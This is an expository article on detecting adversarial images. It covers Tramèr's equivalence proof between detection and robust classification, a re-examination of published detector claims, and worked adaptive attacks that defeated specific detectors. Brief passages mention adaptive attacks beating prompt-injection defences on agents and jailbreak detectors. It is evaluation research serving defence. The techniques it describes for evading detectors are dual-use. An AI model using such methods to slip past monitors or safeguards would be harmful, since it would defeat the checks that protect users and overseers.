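To explain the difference, Jiang and colleagues measured how far an attack moves the features that the detector uses, relative to their original size:

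$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the attack's change to the difference map was nearly as large as the original map. An accurate reconstruction leaves the classifier only a faint difference to use, which a small change to the image can overwhelm. LaRE² had lower $\rho$ values, especially on FLUX images, where it was also the most robust.

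To save computation, Jiang and colleagues did not backpropagate through the diffusion model during adversarial training. For DIRE, they altered the difference maps directly instead of the images, so the classifier never trained on the changes that a real attack produces. DIRE's collapse therefore doesn't show that full adversarial training would fail. For LaRE², the training attacks ignored the gradient through the reconstruction error. Its 90.3% on FLUX is the best result for any countermeasure in the study, but LaRE² also draws random noise for each image, and the early figures for DiffPure show how much randomness and incomplete gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is before others attack it.

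## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

The results so far give little evidence that detecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly, but the failure of many detectors doesn't prove that the next one will fail. Tramèr addressed the question with a proof.

Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that defence A, an ordinary classifier, has 90% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The second is that defence B, which can also reject inputs, has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most specialists would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without external data reached only about 79% at that budget in 2021. The second is harder to judge, because rejecting an attack sounds easier than classifying it correctly, but the budget is twice as large. Tramèr proved that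 the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter.

### Risk with and without rejection

Let $f$ be a classifier, and let $f_\perp$ be a complete system that returns either a label or the symbol $\perp$, meaning "rejected". Let $d(x,\hat x)$ be the distance between a natural image $x$ and an altered one $\hat x$, and let $y$ be the correct label. The clean risk is the probability that a natural image gets anything other than its correct label. The robust risk of a classifier at distance $\epsilon$ is

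$$R_\epsilon(f)=P\big[\text{some }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\text{ has }f(\hat x)\ne y\big],$$

and the robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\perp}_\epsilon(f_\perp)=P\big[f_\perp(x)\ne y,\text{ or some }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon\text{ has }f_\perp(\hat x)\notin\{y,\perp\}\big].$$

The system may reject altered images, but it has to label the natural image correctly. Without that condition, a system that rejected everything would have zero risk. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk.

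### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose $f_\perp$ has clean risk $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that handles a possibly altered image $\hat x$ as follows.

1. Run $f_\perp$ on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
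3. If no such image exists, guess.

The theorem states that this classifier has clean risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

The classifier makes no more errors on natural images than $f_\perp$ does, because it copies every label that $f_\perp$ gives them, and the images that $f_\perp$ rejects already count as errors for $f_\perp$.

For the robust part, take a natural image $x$ on which $f_\perp$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$. If $f_\perp$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f_\perp$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f_\perp$ accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

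$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

Since $f_\perp$ accepts $x'$ and is robust up to distance $\epsilon$, it gives $x'$ the correct label. The classifier is therefore right on every image where the original system was robust.

Suppose an image is a single number, with $\epsilon=8$ and a natural frog at 0. The system labels everything within 3 of the frog "frog", rejects anything between 3 and 8 away, and labels everything beyond that "truck". An attacker with a budget of 4 moves the frog to 4, where the system rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where every accepted point is labelled "frog". If the attacker could reach 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might return "truck".

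The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender uses only the strings 000 and 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because turning one valid string into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit. If 000 arrives as 010, the nearest valid string is 000, but if it arrives as 011, the nearest is 111, which is wrong. In Tramèr's construction, natural images correspond to the valid strings, the attack to the transmission errors, and the search for a nearby accepted image to the search for the nearest valid string.

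### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse turns a classifier $f$ with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector. The detector runs $f$ on the input, then searches for an image within $\epsilon/2$ that $f$ labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise it returns $f$'s label for the input.

If $f$ is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on a natural image $x$, it labels every image within that distance of $x$ correctly, so the system accepts $x$. If the system also accepted an altered image $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and gave it a wrong label, every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ would have that wrong label, including the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$. But that point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where every label is correct, so this can't happen. The robust risk with detection at $\epsilon$ is therefore at most $\beta$.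 Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a halfway point, which not every metric guarantees. One always exists for L2 and L-infinity.

This direction lowers accuracy on natural images, because the system also rejects images that the classifier labels correctly but whose label an attacker could have changed. With the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data, the construction would turn 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 into the same robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, if the attack used to measure that figure found every weakness. Accuracy on natural images would fall from 93.6% to 75.28%.

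The theorem also implies that some limits on classifiers apply to detectors. For certain artificial tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust risk at some distance $\epsilon$, however much computation it uses. Any system with detection that has the same clean accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's paper prints $\epsilon/2$, but the theorem supports only $2\epsilon$.) The theorem doesn't extend limits that were proved only for classifiers with bounded computing time, because the classifier it constructs has no such bound.

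### Converting a published claim

Papers on detection usually report the rates of false positives and missed attacks instead of robust accuracy, but these rates can be used to bound it. The system fails on an image only if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version, or the detector misses an attack. The robust risk with detection is therefore at most the sum of the rates of these three errors.

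Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 and tested it with adaptive attacks at an L2 distance of 4, a typical change of 18 brightness levels per colour value. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The risk is then at most

$$5\%+19\%+20\%=44\%,$$

which leaves a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The true figure could be higher, because the sum counts an image twice if, for instance, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it.

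The theorem implies that such a detector could be turned into a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. He concluded that the adaptive attack was probably much weaker than the strongest possible one.

The same detector's MNIST results are even stranger, because the reported rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74% against L2 changes of up to 8.9. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector can reject without also rejecting natural images.

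### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the same conversion to 14 published detectors and compared each claim at distance $\epsilon$ with the best classifier he could find at $\epsilon/2$. In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any then known.

The table gives his CIFAR-10 results. It includes Raghuram and colleagues' detector, three detectors described earlier (by Feinman, Lee and Roth, each with colleagues), and detectors by Miller and colleagues, by Ma and Liu, by Li and colleagues, and by Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. The percentages for detectors are lower bounds.

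| Detector | Attack distance $\epsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
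| Lee and colleagues | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

The margins vary a lot. One of the 12, an ImageNet detector by Yu and colleagues, implied a robust accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied 76% on the same dataset, compared with 30%.

Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a doubtful mathematical proof: the method seems to yield something much stronger, which its inventors never discuss. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. A developer could reply that the paper never claimed robustness to every attack either. Most of the 14 papers report results only for fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. The LID detector, for example, implies at least 99% on MNIST,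 where the best classifier reached 72%, but Ma and colleagues presented it mainly as a way to study adversarial images. For such papers, the survey shows how far detecting fixed attacks is from robustness, but it doesn't show that the developers overstated their results.

The conversion can also miss a weak detector. It implied nothing remarkable for two detectors, Jha and colleagues' ImageNet detector and Roth and colleagues' log-odds test, yet an attack that matched the log-odds test's statistics reduced its detection rate to zero.

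### Do today's classifiers change the comparison?

Three detection claims for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 imply accuracies under attack that the best classifiers did not reach in 2021 and still do not reach in 2026. Lee and colleagues' claim implies 81% at a perturbation budget of 10/255, and Li and colleagues' implies 80% at 13/255. No classifier in Bunzel's July 2026 data exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, and a larger budget can only lower that figure. Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% at 2/255. The most accurate of the 98 robust classifiers that Bunzel lists for L-infinity attacks labels only 95.23% of images correctly without an attack, so none of them could reach 96% under attack.

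Sources differ on which network holds the record. Bunzel ranks one by Amini and colleagues first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks one by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Both are WideResNet-94-16 networks, and this disagreement doesn't affect the comparison.

L2 attacks can't be checked in the same way, because RobustBench tests classifiers only at a distance of 0.5, where the 20 listed models average 76.36%, and checking the survey would require figures at distances from 0.85 to 2. Tramèr's figure of 10% at distance 2 also calls for some caution, because researchers have had little reason to train networks for so large a change. A network trained for it would probably do better, but it would have to score more than five times as high to match the claim.

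Even if detection is nearly as hard as classification, the theorem's factor of two leaves room for rejection to help substantially. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 46.95% accuracy under a standard collection of attacks at 8/255, but only 22.29% at 16/255. By the converse theorem, a system allowed to reject inputs could in principle keep about 47% accuracy at 16/255, more than twice the classifier's, though its clean accuracy would also fall to about 47%.

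### Computation, data and distance

Nobody could run the constructed classifier exactly. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, which gives around $10^{2931}$ images to search. Gradient descent might find an accepted image much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to find one when the detector is a neural network. An approximate search could still help an evaluator. If it starts from an image altered by at most $\epsilon/2$ and reaches an accepted image with a wrong label, that image is a successful attack on the detector at distance $\epsilon$.

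People can usually label slightly altered images correctly, so the existence of a robust classifier is not surprising in itself. Tramèr's argument depends on the construction needing no new training data, since it only adds computation to a finished detector. If data rather than computation limits robust classification, a slow classifier with record robustness is about as surprising as a fast one.

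There is some evidence for that. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a synthetic task with Gaussian classes, a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the networks fit the attacks they train on, but they fail on new images. More data helps with that kind of failure.

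But this is the weakest step in the argument, and Tramèr says he doesn't know whether extra computation could make classifiers more robust. For some artificial tasks built from cryptography, robust classification is possible only with an impractical amount of computation. He doubts that classifying photographs is like this, because human vision seems to be both robust and efficient. If somebody found a way to make classifiers much more robust by using more computation on each image, a strong detection claim would look less suspicious.

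The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Researchers measure the size of an adversarial patch, which replaces one connected region of an image, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't obey the inequality. Suppose an attacker changes a 5×5 patch in one corner of a 32×32 image and then another in the opposite corner. Each change covers 25 pixels, but a single square patch containing both would cover all 1,024. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to patches. It also doesn't cover batch tests, because its definitions concern one image at a time.

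### Certified detectors

A certified defence has a mathematical proof, for each input it covers, that no change within the budget can cause an undetected error. No later attack can push its robust accuracy below the certified figure, so certified defences are a cleaner test of whether a detector can cover twice the distance.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues certified 39% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a distance of 4/255, and 33% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' 2021 detector had a certified robust accuracy with detection of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In both comparisons, the detector's accuracy is almost the same as the classifier's at half the distance, as the theorem would suggest.

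That is only two pairs of numbers, and Tramèr considers the theorem less informative here. With unlimited time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so a slow classifier with a record certificate would not be surprising.

A certified classifier also makes the converse construction practical. The system tries to certify the input, rather than searching for a nearby image with a different label, and rejects the input if certification fails. With Zhang and colleagues' classifier, this would guarantee 39% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. But the system would also reject more than half of natural images, because certification fails for them too.

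### One detector for each class

Yin and colleagues apply adversarial training to detection by training a separate detector $h_k$ for each class $k$. It should give natural images of its own class a high score, and images from other classes a low score even after an attacker has done everything possible to raise it:

$$\min_{h_k}\;E_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big]+E_{x\in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big].$$

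The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only images from other classes. Yin and colleagues use the detectors in two ways. In the *integrated* system, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The *generative* system has no separate classifier; it picks the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is low.

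They trained the CIFAR-10 detectors against 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. Longer attacks hardly affected them. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.9234 with 40 steps to 0.9203 with 500. They also measured how far an attacker had to move images for all of them to evade the system while it still accepted 95% of natural images. The mean L2 distance was 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the dropout detector, the hardest to evade in Carlini and Wagner's survey.

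Yin and colleagues also attacked the whole integrated system. They first built a combined function like Carlini and Wagner's, but the search tended to get stuck, with the classifier's answer flipping back and forth while the detectors still rejected the image. They had more success with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes.

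Tramèr and colleagues expected these detectors to resist their own attack as well, until they noticed a flaw in that last step. Suppose the classifier labels an altered frog "truck", the truck detector scores it −4, the ship detector scores it −1, and the system accepts scores above 0. The attack raises the ship score because it is the highest. But the system uses only the truck detector for an image labelled "truck", so it still rejects the image, and the attacker has wasted part of the budget. The attack on the generative system had a related flaw, because it could raise the scores for "ship" and "frog" by the same amount, which improves its objective without changing the answer.

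They fixed this by targeting one wrong class $t$ at a time. Against the integrated system, the attack raises the classifier's logit for $t$ until $t$ leads by a small margin, then raises only detector $t$'s score. It runs 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result. At 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the integrated system's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, and the generative system's from 55% to 37%.

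The detectors were much weaker than they had appeared, but they still kept some accuracy under attack. With 200 steps and ten random restarts, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a much better attack unlikely. The remaining 37% is still poor for a system that can refuse to label an image. Mądry and colleagues' classifier, which has to label every image, kept 46.9% at the same budget in Yin and colleagues' own tests. The detectors may do worse partly because training never alters images of a detector's own class, so the correct detector doesn't learn to keep its score high under attack. Tramèr and colleagues suggested attacking all the detectors during training.

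These tests used the L-infinity norm. The survey of 14 detectors lists a much bolder claim by Yin and colleagues for the L2 norm, which was not tested with the improved attack.

### Training against orthogonal gradient descent

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* goes further and claims almost complete success. Its method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate image network to label inputs as natural or adversarial. In each training round, orthogonal gradient descent searches for images that fool both the classifier and the current detector, and the detector then trains on equal numbers of these images and clean ones.

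Six detectors trained only on ordinary PGD images detected new PGD images with an AUROC of 1.00. Against the orthogonal attack, their average AUROC was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 on both SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, so the altered images scored as more natural than the natural ones. After RADAR training, the averages at a budget of 16/255 were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, respectively. With the false positive rate at 5%, the orthogonal attack succeeded 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the selective attack 2%. On the other two datasets, both attacks' success rates rounded to zero.

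The theorem shows how strong this claim is. The ResNet-50 classifier mislabels 6.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and its detector misses almost no attacks but flags 5% of natural images as attacks. Robust accuracy with detection is therefore about 88% at 16/255. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with about 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the current record is 75.28%. The detector reached this level after training on only 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

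Results within the paper also suggest that the attacks were too weak. An attacker with a large budget can use any image that a smaller budget allows, so the true success rate can't fall as the budget grows. Yet in tests at different budgets, the detectors generally did worse against smaller changes, and up to 17% of orthogonal attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A comparison table likewise gives RADAR a robust accuracy of 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at the larger budget of 8/255. The attacks at larger budgets therefore missed images that would have succeeded, although the paper interprets the trend as better detection of larger changes.

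The step size may be part of the problem. At 0.03, one step covers almost half of the 16/255 budget, so the search could jump back and forth across the allowed range without settling. The paper also reports that the attacker's loss levels off early at a high value, and interprets this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also level off this way if the search had run out of useful gradient.

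The 99.8% can't be robust accuracy in Tramèr's sense either, because the CIFAR-10 classifiers label only 92% to 94% of clean images correctly, and robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The figures for the older detectors in the same table equal 100% minus the attack success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues measured, so the column apparently leaves out the classifier's mistakes and the false positives. At the threshold used in these tests, the system rejects one natural image in 20, which weakens the paper's claim that RADAR avoids a trade-off by leaving the classifier unchanged.

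## How should a detector be tested?

RADAR's developers attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, but their results show signs that the attack searched badly. A developer therefore has to show both that an informed attack failed and that it was a good attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, five of which include a detector, although most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks (at least three had not). Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and they blame how the developers had used existing ones.

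Their lessons and Carlini and Wagner's recommendations from 2017 suggest the following procedure.

1. State what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may change, and how many false positives the system can tolerate.
2. Run a strong attack on the classifier alone and count how many of the resulting images the detector rejects.
3. Build a loss that is low only when the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector accepts the image, then minimise it.
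4. Check that the optimiser really lowers this loss. Vary the steps, restarts and losses until more effort hardly changes the result.
5. Attack without the detector's gradients, using substitute networks and repeated queries.
6. Report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

### Start with an attacker who doesn't know

An attacker who is unaware of the detector is the weakest of the three kinds, so a detector that fails against this attacker needs no further testing. The test should still use a strong iterative attack. Carlini and Wagner also advise against testing only on MNIST, because the defences in their survey that were tested only on MNIST typically performed badly on CIFAR-10.

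Passing this test means little by itself. One defence in the survey blurred each image before classifying it, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it. This removed the wrong label from 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples, and an attacker unaware of the blur needed about three times the distortion to survive it. But averaging is a convolutional layer, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier as a single network, and the mean distortion was no higher than without the defence. Defences for language-model inputs show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. On one agent in *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences nearly stopped a fixed attack, but an adaptive attack regained success against four of them.

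### Does a low loss mean success?

Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss function inconsistent if an image that minimises it can still fail to evade the system. The fault is then in the loss itself, so more computing power wouldn't help. They found this problem in many evaluations.

One of their thirteen defences detects altered speech recordings. It transcribes the whole recording and then its first half alone, and rejects the recording if the second transcript doesn't match the beginning of the first. Its developers tried three adaptive attacks, including one that aimed for the right transcript in both cases. The success rate was low even with no limit on the changes to the recording.

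That result had to be a mistake, because an attacker who can change the recording without limit can replace it with a natural recording of the target sentence. Tramèr and colleagues corrected several details of the attack, most importantly how it decides which part of the target sentence the first half of the recording should match. They based the length of that part on the current transcript of the first half. The new attack succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

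Testing with a very large budget is a similar check for image classifiers. The paper proposing one defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. At a budget of 0.031, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy from a claimed 57% to 5%.

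### Did the attack search hard enough?

Even an attack with a consistent loss can fail if the optimiser stops too early. One defence combines several networks trained to disagree with one another, and its developers tested it with an attack of ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. An image that starts at the centre of the allowed range can reach the edge in ten such steps only if it never changes direction. The table shows the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 0.01 as Tramèr and colleagues improved the search.

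| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The developers' attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| Also 250 steps | 10% |
| Also three attempts per image | 7% |
| Also a newer attack on the images still classified correctly | 0% |

The loss did not have to change. A developer who stopped testing at the second row would have found a serious weakness but still overestimated the defence.

Sometimes an attack fails because the gradient is unreliable. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest responses in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by measuring how the output changed under 20,000 small changes to the image and following the average slope. Their attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from 50.0%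 to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

Attacks that use only the system's outputs help to find such problems. Some use changes in the scores to estimate which way to move the input, and others need only the final decision. A limited-knowledge test is worth running even when the informed attack fails, because if a substitute network or a query-based attack beats the gradient attack, the developer learns that the gradient attack was too weak. Carlini and Wagner considered such a test worthwhile only if the unaware attack had failed and the informed one had succeeded, since in theory an attacker who knows less can't do better.

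### Six errors in thirteen evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues group their lessons into six themes, each corresponding to an error in testing. The table gives one CIFAR-10 example for each theme, though several defences illustrate more than one.

| Error | Example | Result of a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out part of the defence | Mixup inference averages predictions over random blends of the input with other images, but the developers' attack did not account for the blending | Accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9% |
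| Spreading effort over parts that hardly matter | A generative classifier computes four losses per class, and the developers attacked everything at once, although only one loss strongly affected the scores | Accuracy fell to 1% |
| Choosing an awkward objective | A network assigns images to the nearest class target, but the usual attack follows cross-entropy instead of that distance | Accuracy fell below 0.5% |
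| Using an inconsistent loss | The attack on Yin and colleagues' integrated system raised the scores of detectors that the system would not consult | Accuracy fell from 30% to 11% |
| Optimising badly | The attack on k-winners-take-all followed gradients that jumped around | Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% |
| Training against a weak attack | ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and its developers combined it with adversarial training | The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone |

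The mixup result also shows why an evaluation needs a baseline. The same adversarially trained network had 42.5% accuracy without mixup, so the defence added 1.4 percentage points. Testing with the original attack had suggested a gain of 14.5 points.

Their general advice is to keep the attack as simple as possible. If a simple attack fails, the evaluator can find out why, but a complicated attack could have failed for many reasons.

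### One detector from claim to break

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images: Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, based a detector on two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes their label, but a gradient attack changes it within a few steps. The detector therefore treats the ease of attacking an image as evidence that nobody has attacked it yet.

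The detector adds noise to the input and measures how much the class probabilities change, similar to what the log-odds detector does with logits. It then runs two attacks on the input, one towards a random class and one towards any other class, and counts the steps each needs. It rejects the input if any of these three numbers is too high. An adversarial image just across the decision boundary should fail the noise test. An image pushed far into the wrong class passes the noise test, but the detector's own attack should need many steps to change its label.

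Yu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge and minimised

$$\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$$

with $\lambda$ set to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10. $L_1$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label, and $L_2$ is low when noise hardly changes the probabilities. The other two terms are for the step counts, which are whole numbers and have no useful gradient, so Yu and colleagues instead rewarded images whose label would change after a single step. The budget was 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels.

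At a false positive rate of 20%, the detector caught at least 49% of the ImageNet attacks in all six settings that Yu and colleagues tried. An older detector, which compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image, caught at most 0.3%. When the attack took larger steps, it passed the noise test more often but also failed the step-count test more often. Yu and colleagues concluded that the two tests conflict, so an attacker who passes one will tend to fail the other.

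Most natural images pass both tests, however, so passing both is possible. The experiment showed only that this attack rarely produced an image that did. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that one optimiser could lower four terms at once, and suspected $L_1$ dominated the others.

In the tests with an unaware attacker, they also noticed that 8.5% of the attacks that used cross-entropy evaded the detector, compared with about 32% of those that used the margin between logits at the same budget. The choice of loss usually makes a difference of a few percentage points at most. They found that the attack in the published code followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. The cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 near a decision boundary and below 0.00001 where the classifier is confident, so the step size varied enormously.

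The detector used the same procedure to count steps. A high count could therefore mean a small gradient rather than a distant boundary, and Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the sign. (The developers told them that they had left it out on purpose.)

The attack that broke the detector doesn't use the four-part loss at all. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$, which passes the noise test but lies too far from the boundary. It then looks along the straight line between $x'$ and the natural image $x$,

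$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,$$

for a point that passes both tests. Trying 1,000 values of $\alpha$ took several minutes per image and sometimes failed, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search is much faster, since 14 halvings narrow the range to less than that.

Suppose the detector allows up to 15 steps. At $\alpha=0.5$ the image passes the noise test but needs 40 steps, so the search moves towards the natural image and tries 0.25. There the image needs 3 steps but fails the noise test, so the search moves back and tries 0.375, which might pass both. The paper prints these two updates the wrong way round. An implementation must also check that the label is still wrong, because the natural image at $\alpha=0$ will usually pass both tests.

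With the original paper's budgets, this reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The search needed only the result of each test, not the detector's gradient.

### Which number should a developer report?

Carlini and Wagner point out that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. On equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false positives is 60% accurate. A detector that catches every attack but rejects 80% of natural images has the same accuracy, although only the first detector could be useful.

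Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many attacks they catch at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of adversarial images above every natural image, and the other 20% below every natural image. Detector B scores 20% of natural images above every adversarial image, and the other 80% below every adversarial image. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, but at a false positive rate of 5%, A catches 80% of attacks and B catches none.

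Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors, uses false positive rates of both 5% and 1%, and describes 1% as closer to what a real system needs because people have to deal with the false alarms. The threshold must also be set using enough data. With 1,000 natural images, a 1% false positive rate means that only ten are flagged, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

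Developers have to report both how often a detector misses attacks and how often it raises false alarms, because improving one rate can worsen the other. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector of malicious web pages on the benchmark's own attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 91.5% and 87.0% against two web-browsing agents to zero against both, but false alarms on harmless versions of the pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other.

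Robust accuracy with detection is the best single number for comparing complete systems because, unlike the AUROC and the true positive rate, it includes the classifier's own mistakes. It has to be calculated from the worst result for each image across all attacks. If one attack evades the system on images 1 to 20 out of 100 and another on images 21 to 40, each succeeds 20% of the time, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 40%. The 49% that Yu and colleagues call their worst case is the lowest average for any one attack, so taking the worst result for each image could have lowered it further.

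Measures with similar names can differ. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) defines "end-to-end accuracy" as the share of all clean and adversarial images that the system handles correctly, by accepting and correctly labelling the clean ones and blocking the adversarial ones. For example, with 100 clean images and one adversarial version of each, a system that handles 90 clean images correctly and blocks 60 adversarial ones has an end-to-end accuracy of 150/200, or 75%. If it mislabels the 40 adversarial images it accepts, its robust accuracy with detection is at most 60%, and could be as low as 50% if the 10 clean failures and 40 adversarial failures involve different original images.

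### How many alarms are real?

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is adversarial, the share of alarms that are real, known as the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 95% of attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are natural.

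| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, about 98% of alarms are false, even though the detector catches nearly every attack. Someone checking them by hand would see 53 natural images for each adversarial one and might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate, but in practice it would also miss more attacks.

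Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate but measures precision on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If a detector caught 95% of attacks, its precision would be 98% on such a test set, but only 4.5% on traffic with one attack per 1,000 inputs. The true and false positive rates don't depend on this mix, so readers can use them to calculate the precision for their own system. The mix can also change suddenly. If one input in ten is adversarial during a sustained attack, 68% of the alarms are real even at a false positive rate of 5%.

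### Can anyone automate the attack?

Developers of robust classifiers can run AutoAttack without designing their own attack, but Tramèr and colleagues note that it can't be applied directly to detectors. It searches for an image that the classifier mislabels, so it would count an image as a success even if the detector rejected it.

An evaluator who treats "adversarial" as an extra class still has to aim the attack at each ordinary wrong class in turn. An attack that accepts any wrong answer could push the image into the extra class, which would mean the detector had caught it. The evaluator also has to deal with detectors whose scores are random, badly scaled or not differentiable.

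Fixed attack tools have limits even for testing classifiers. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Tramèr's team argues that, for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so people must design adaptive attacks by hand.

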